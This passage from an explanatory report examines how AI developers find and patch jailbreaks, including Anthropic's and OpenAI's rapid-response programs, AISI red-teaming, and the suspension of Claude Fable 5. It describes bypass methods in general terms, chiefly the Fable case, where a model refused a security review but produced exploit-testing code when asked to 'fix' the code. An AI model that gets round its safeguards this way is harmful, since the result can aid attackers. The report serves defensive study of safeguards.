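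FAR.AI's attacks also suggest that a useful update has to block new prompts built from publicly known techniques. Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts already. Many of the rewritten versions worked against Grok and Gemini, so any patches those two models had received did not cover them.

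## How rapid response has worked in deployed systems

In May 2025, Anthropic made rapid response part of its plans for a commercial product, Claude Opus 4. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that company policy requires for certain dangerous models. The concern with Opus 4 was that it might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that it could, but could not rule this out.

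The policy also requires Anthropic to find and fix jailbreaks before they can add much to anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the research by Peng and colleagues as an important reason to think this is feasible. The plan also relies on guard classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, to make universal jailbreaks rare enough for the company to deal with each one.

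### Anthropic's plan

Anthropic's rapid response plan depends on misuse taking a long time. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days should not be enough. But it acknowledges someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and carry it out without further help. The main analysis leaves out such cases, and Anthropic says its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. It considers these threats less likely, but is not certain.

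Anthropic looks for jailbreaks in three main ways. Offline monitoring reviews conversations afterwards with classifiers that can be more powerful than the live guards, because no user is waiting for them. A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on quality and breadth. The top reward works out to $520 an hour if a skilled person needs 50 hours to find one. Contractors also search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and for credentials stolen from customers who are exempt from the guards.

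The bounty also helps Anthropic test its monitoring, because the company can check how many of the participants' successful jailbreaks the offline classifiers flag. This gives some idea of what the monitoring misses in ordinary traffic, though criminals may take more care to avoid detection than bounty hunters do.

Once Anthropic has found a jailbreak, it can often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days. An attack that exposes a fundamental flaw may require a new kind of defense, which takes weeks to months. The exchange classifier was one such defense. Anthropic's response also depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how useful the resulting answers are, and how much a fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

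### A test on later attacks

To test rapid response, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its prototype guards and split them into an earlier and a later half. It used jailbreak proliferation on the earlier prompts and trained a guard on the results. The attack success rate on the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is a better test than RapidResponseBench in one respect, because the later prompts are what people actually tried next rather than variants that researchers prepared. But as in that benchmark, nobody was attacking the updated guard, and some participants were probably still refining ideas from the earlier half.

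The update also raised the false positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%, which is one more blocked question in every 28. A few more updates like it would make the model much less useful to biologists. Anthropic thinks that training the guard on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce the problem.

Evaluating the new guard took an hour or two, longer than training it, and deployment can add days. Faster training would therefore barely shorten the response time. Finding jailbreaks sooner or speeding up the release process would help more.

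Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. Under the earlier timing formula, finding the next jailbreak would therefore take at least four to nine times as long as patching the last one. If a patch takes 10 days, finding another jailbreak would take at least 40 to 90 days. A project that needs 60 days of access would then take at least 300 to 600 days, which is a useful delay, although a patient attacker could wait it out.

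The prediction leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. Anthropic considers these a smaller risk because bounty hunters, or people who post jailbreaks online, would probably find the same ones soon. This seems reasonable for simple tricks but less convincing for a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to develop, since few other people would be trying the same approach.

### OpenAI's experience

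OpenAI described a similar process in July 2025, in the safety documentation for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software. The company finds jailbreaks through social media, a bug bounty and its own traffic. A team then reproduces each one, confirms that the monitors missed it, patches the monitors, and decides whether the main model needs retraining. OpenAI also assumed that a biological attacker would need to use the model for weeks or months.

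AISI tested these biological safeguards from May to August 2025, meeting with OpenAI about once a week. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI addressed some of these weaknesses by training its classifiers. Others were configuration errors that let harmful content through unchecked, so classifier training would not have fixed them.

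By the end of this period, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many warnings. An ordinary user would probably have lost their account before succeeding. This is some of the best evidence that repeated repairs can make the next jailbreak harder to find, although OpenAI was also strengthening its safeguards in other ways.

OpenAI fixed a different pair of flaws within one business day of a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer that ChatGPT agent was using. Because they were in the product's security, the one-day repair is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI can update a guard.

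The record on cyberattacks is less encouraging. After AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. According to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

AISI then found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as developing software exploits, and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The patches therefore seem to have blocked particular attacks but not the general methods behind them.

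AISI's testers could read the guard's rules and reasoning, which real attackers cannot do, so the task would be harder for an outsider than their speed suggests. In FAR.AI's test, by contrast, none of the 1,500 attacks was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that series. The model seems to have been well protected against reworked public techniques, but not against experts who could study the defense and adapt.

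OpenAI also attacked GPT-5.6 with its own automated tools. The best universal jailbreak they found solved 10% of tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the same jailbreak solved none, but this result doesn't cover modified versions of it.

The assumption that an attacker needs a lot of time is also weaker for cyberattacks. OpenAI expects serious misuse to require dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, but an AI agent can go through hundreds of steps in one session. If a single jailbreak works for the whole session, the attacker may finish before anyone reads the first alert.

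By September 2026, OpenAI was running a rapid-response program around the clock while also working to make its models more robust from the start. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company retests old jailbreaks to make sure that later changes have not made them work again. OpenAI also trained its new model, Astra, to refuse 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI (2026) had doubled its top reward for a universal biological jailbreak to $50,000.

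### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

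Anthropic understood that the order rested on a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, read the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request. The researchers had used code with known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. Moussouris explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

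Part of the disagreement arises because such a script can be used both to test a repair and to exploit the flaw. To check whether a repair works, a defender may need code that tries to exploit the original flaw. Moussouris describes the scripts as ordinary tests, while Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one official as saying the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. A source at Anthropic said instead that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, and provided no details of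 the threat.

The officials had some reason for concern. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official also told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. If only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, even a small gap might be an early sign of a larger one.

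Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company suspected that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible" for any developer, so it had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop and to detect the ones that succeeded. To help with detection, it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, despite objections from customers. Under this approach, the discovery of a minor jailbreak was to be expected.

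Anthropic later tested whether the jailbreak had given the researchers anything new. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the one exploit demonstration. Although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, this is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have obtained, since known and planted flaws may be much easier to find than those only a model like Mythos can find.

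Moussouris went further, arguing that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need to find, repair and test flaws every day. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Other security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but by her account they had not read the paper, so their support adds little to the technical case.

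### The patch and the safety margin

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the answers that get past the classifier may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

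The 99% figure applies to one known technique, not to new variants of it. The 19 days between the suspension and the return do not measure how fast Anthropic can patch a jailbreak. The company was also negotiating with the government during that time, and the models could not return until the order was lifted, no matter how soon the classifier was ready.

Moussouris was partly right about the drawback. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. In a later post, Anthropic lists debugging and fixing simple vulnerabilities among the harmless activities its classifiers are not meant to block. Anthropic could evidently block the technique, but only by also blocking some of the work it wanted to allow.

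Fable already had what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers is therefore likely to reach only this harmless material. Anthropic believes the Amazon jailbreak was of this kind. It considers a jailbreak that unlocks one specific dangerous task more serious, and a universal jailbreak the most serious.

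A margin makes rapid response safer because the first successful jailbreaks are more likely to be minor, which can give the developer time to repair the defense before someone finds a serious one. But the developer gets no such warning if the first successful jailbreak is universal. A margin also inconveniences legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that even before the suspension, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

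### Deciding which jailbreaks are urgent

The dispute over Fable was largely about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to decide. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

The score combines four judgments: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. The total sets a minimum rating. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the developer has no near-term way to fix the flaw, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that the developer cannot patch quickly may therefore justify a stronger response, such as restricting access, than its score alone suggests. For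 the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and it gets a 0, however easy it is to use. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon jailbreak would probably get a 0. Officials might reasonably object that the scale favors the company's side of the argument, since it judges a jailbreak by what it has been shown to unlock and not by what it might unlock next. An independent team could help settle this by trying the technique on harder targets.

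A jailbreak's severity rating can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw. As other models catch up, a jailbreak that needs an urgent patch at launch may not need one a year later.
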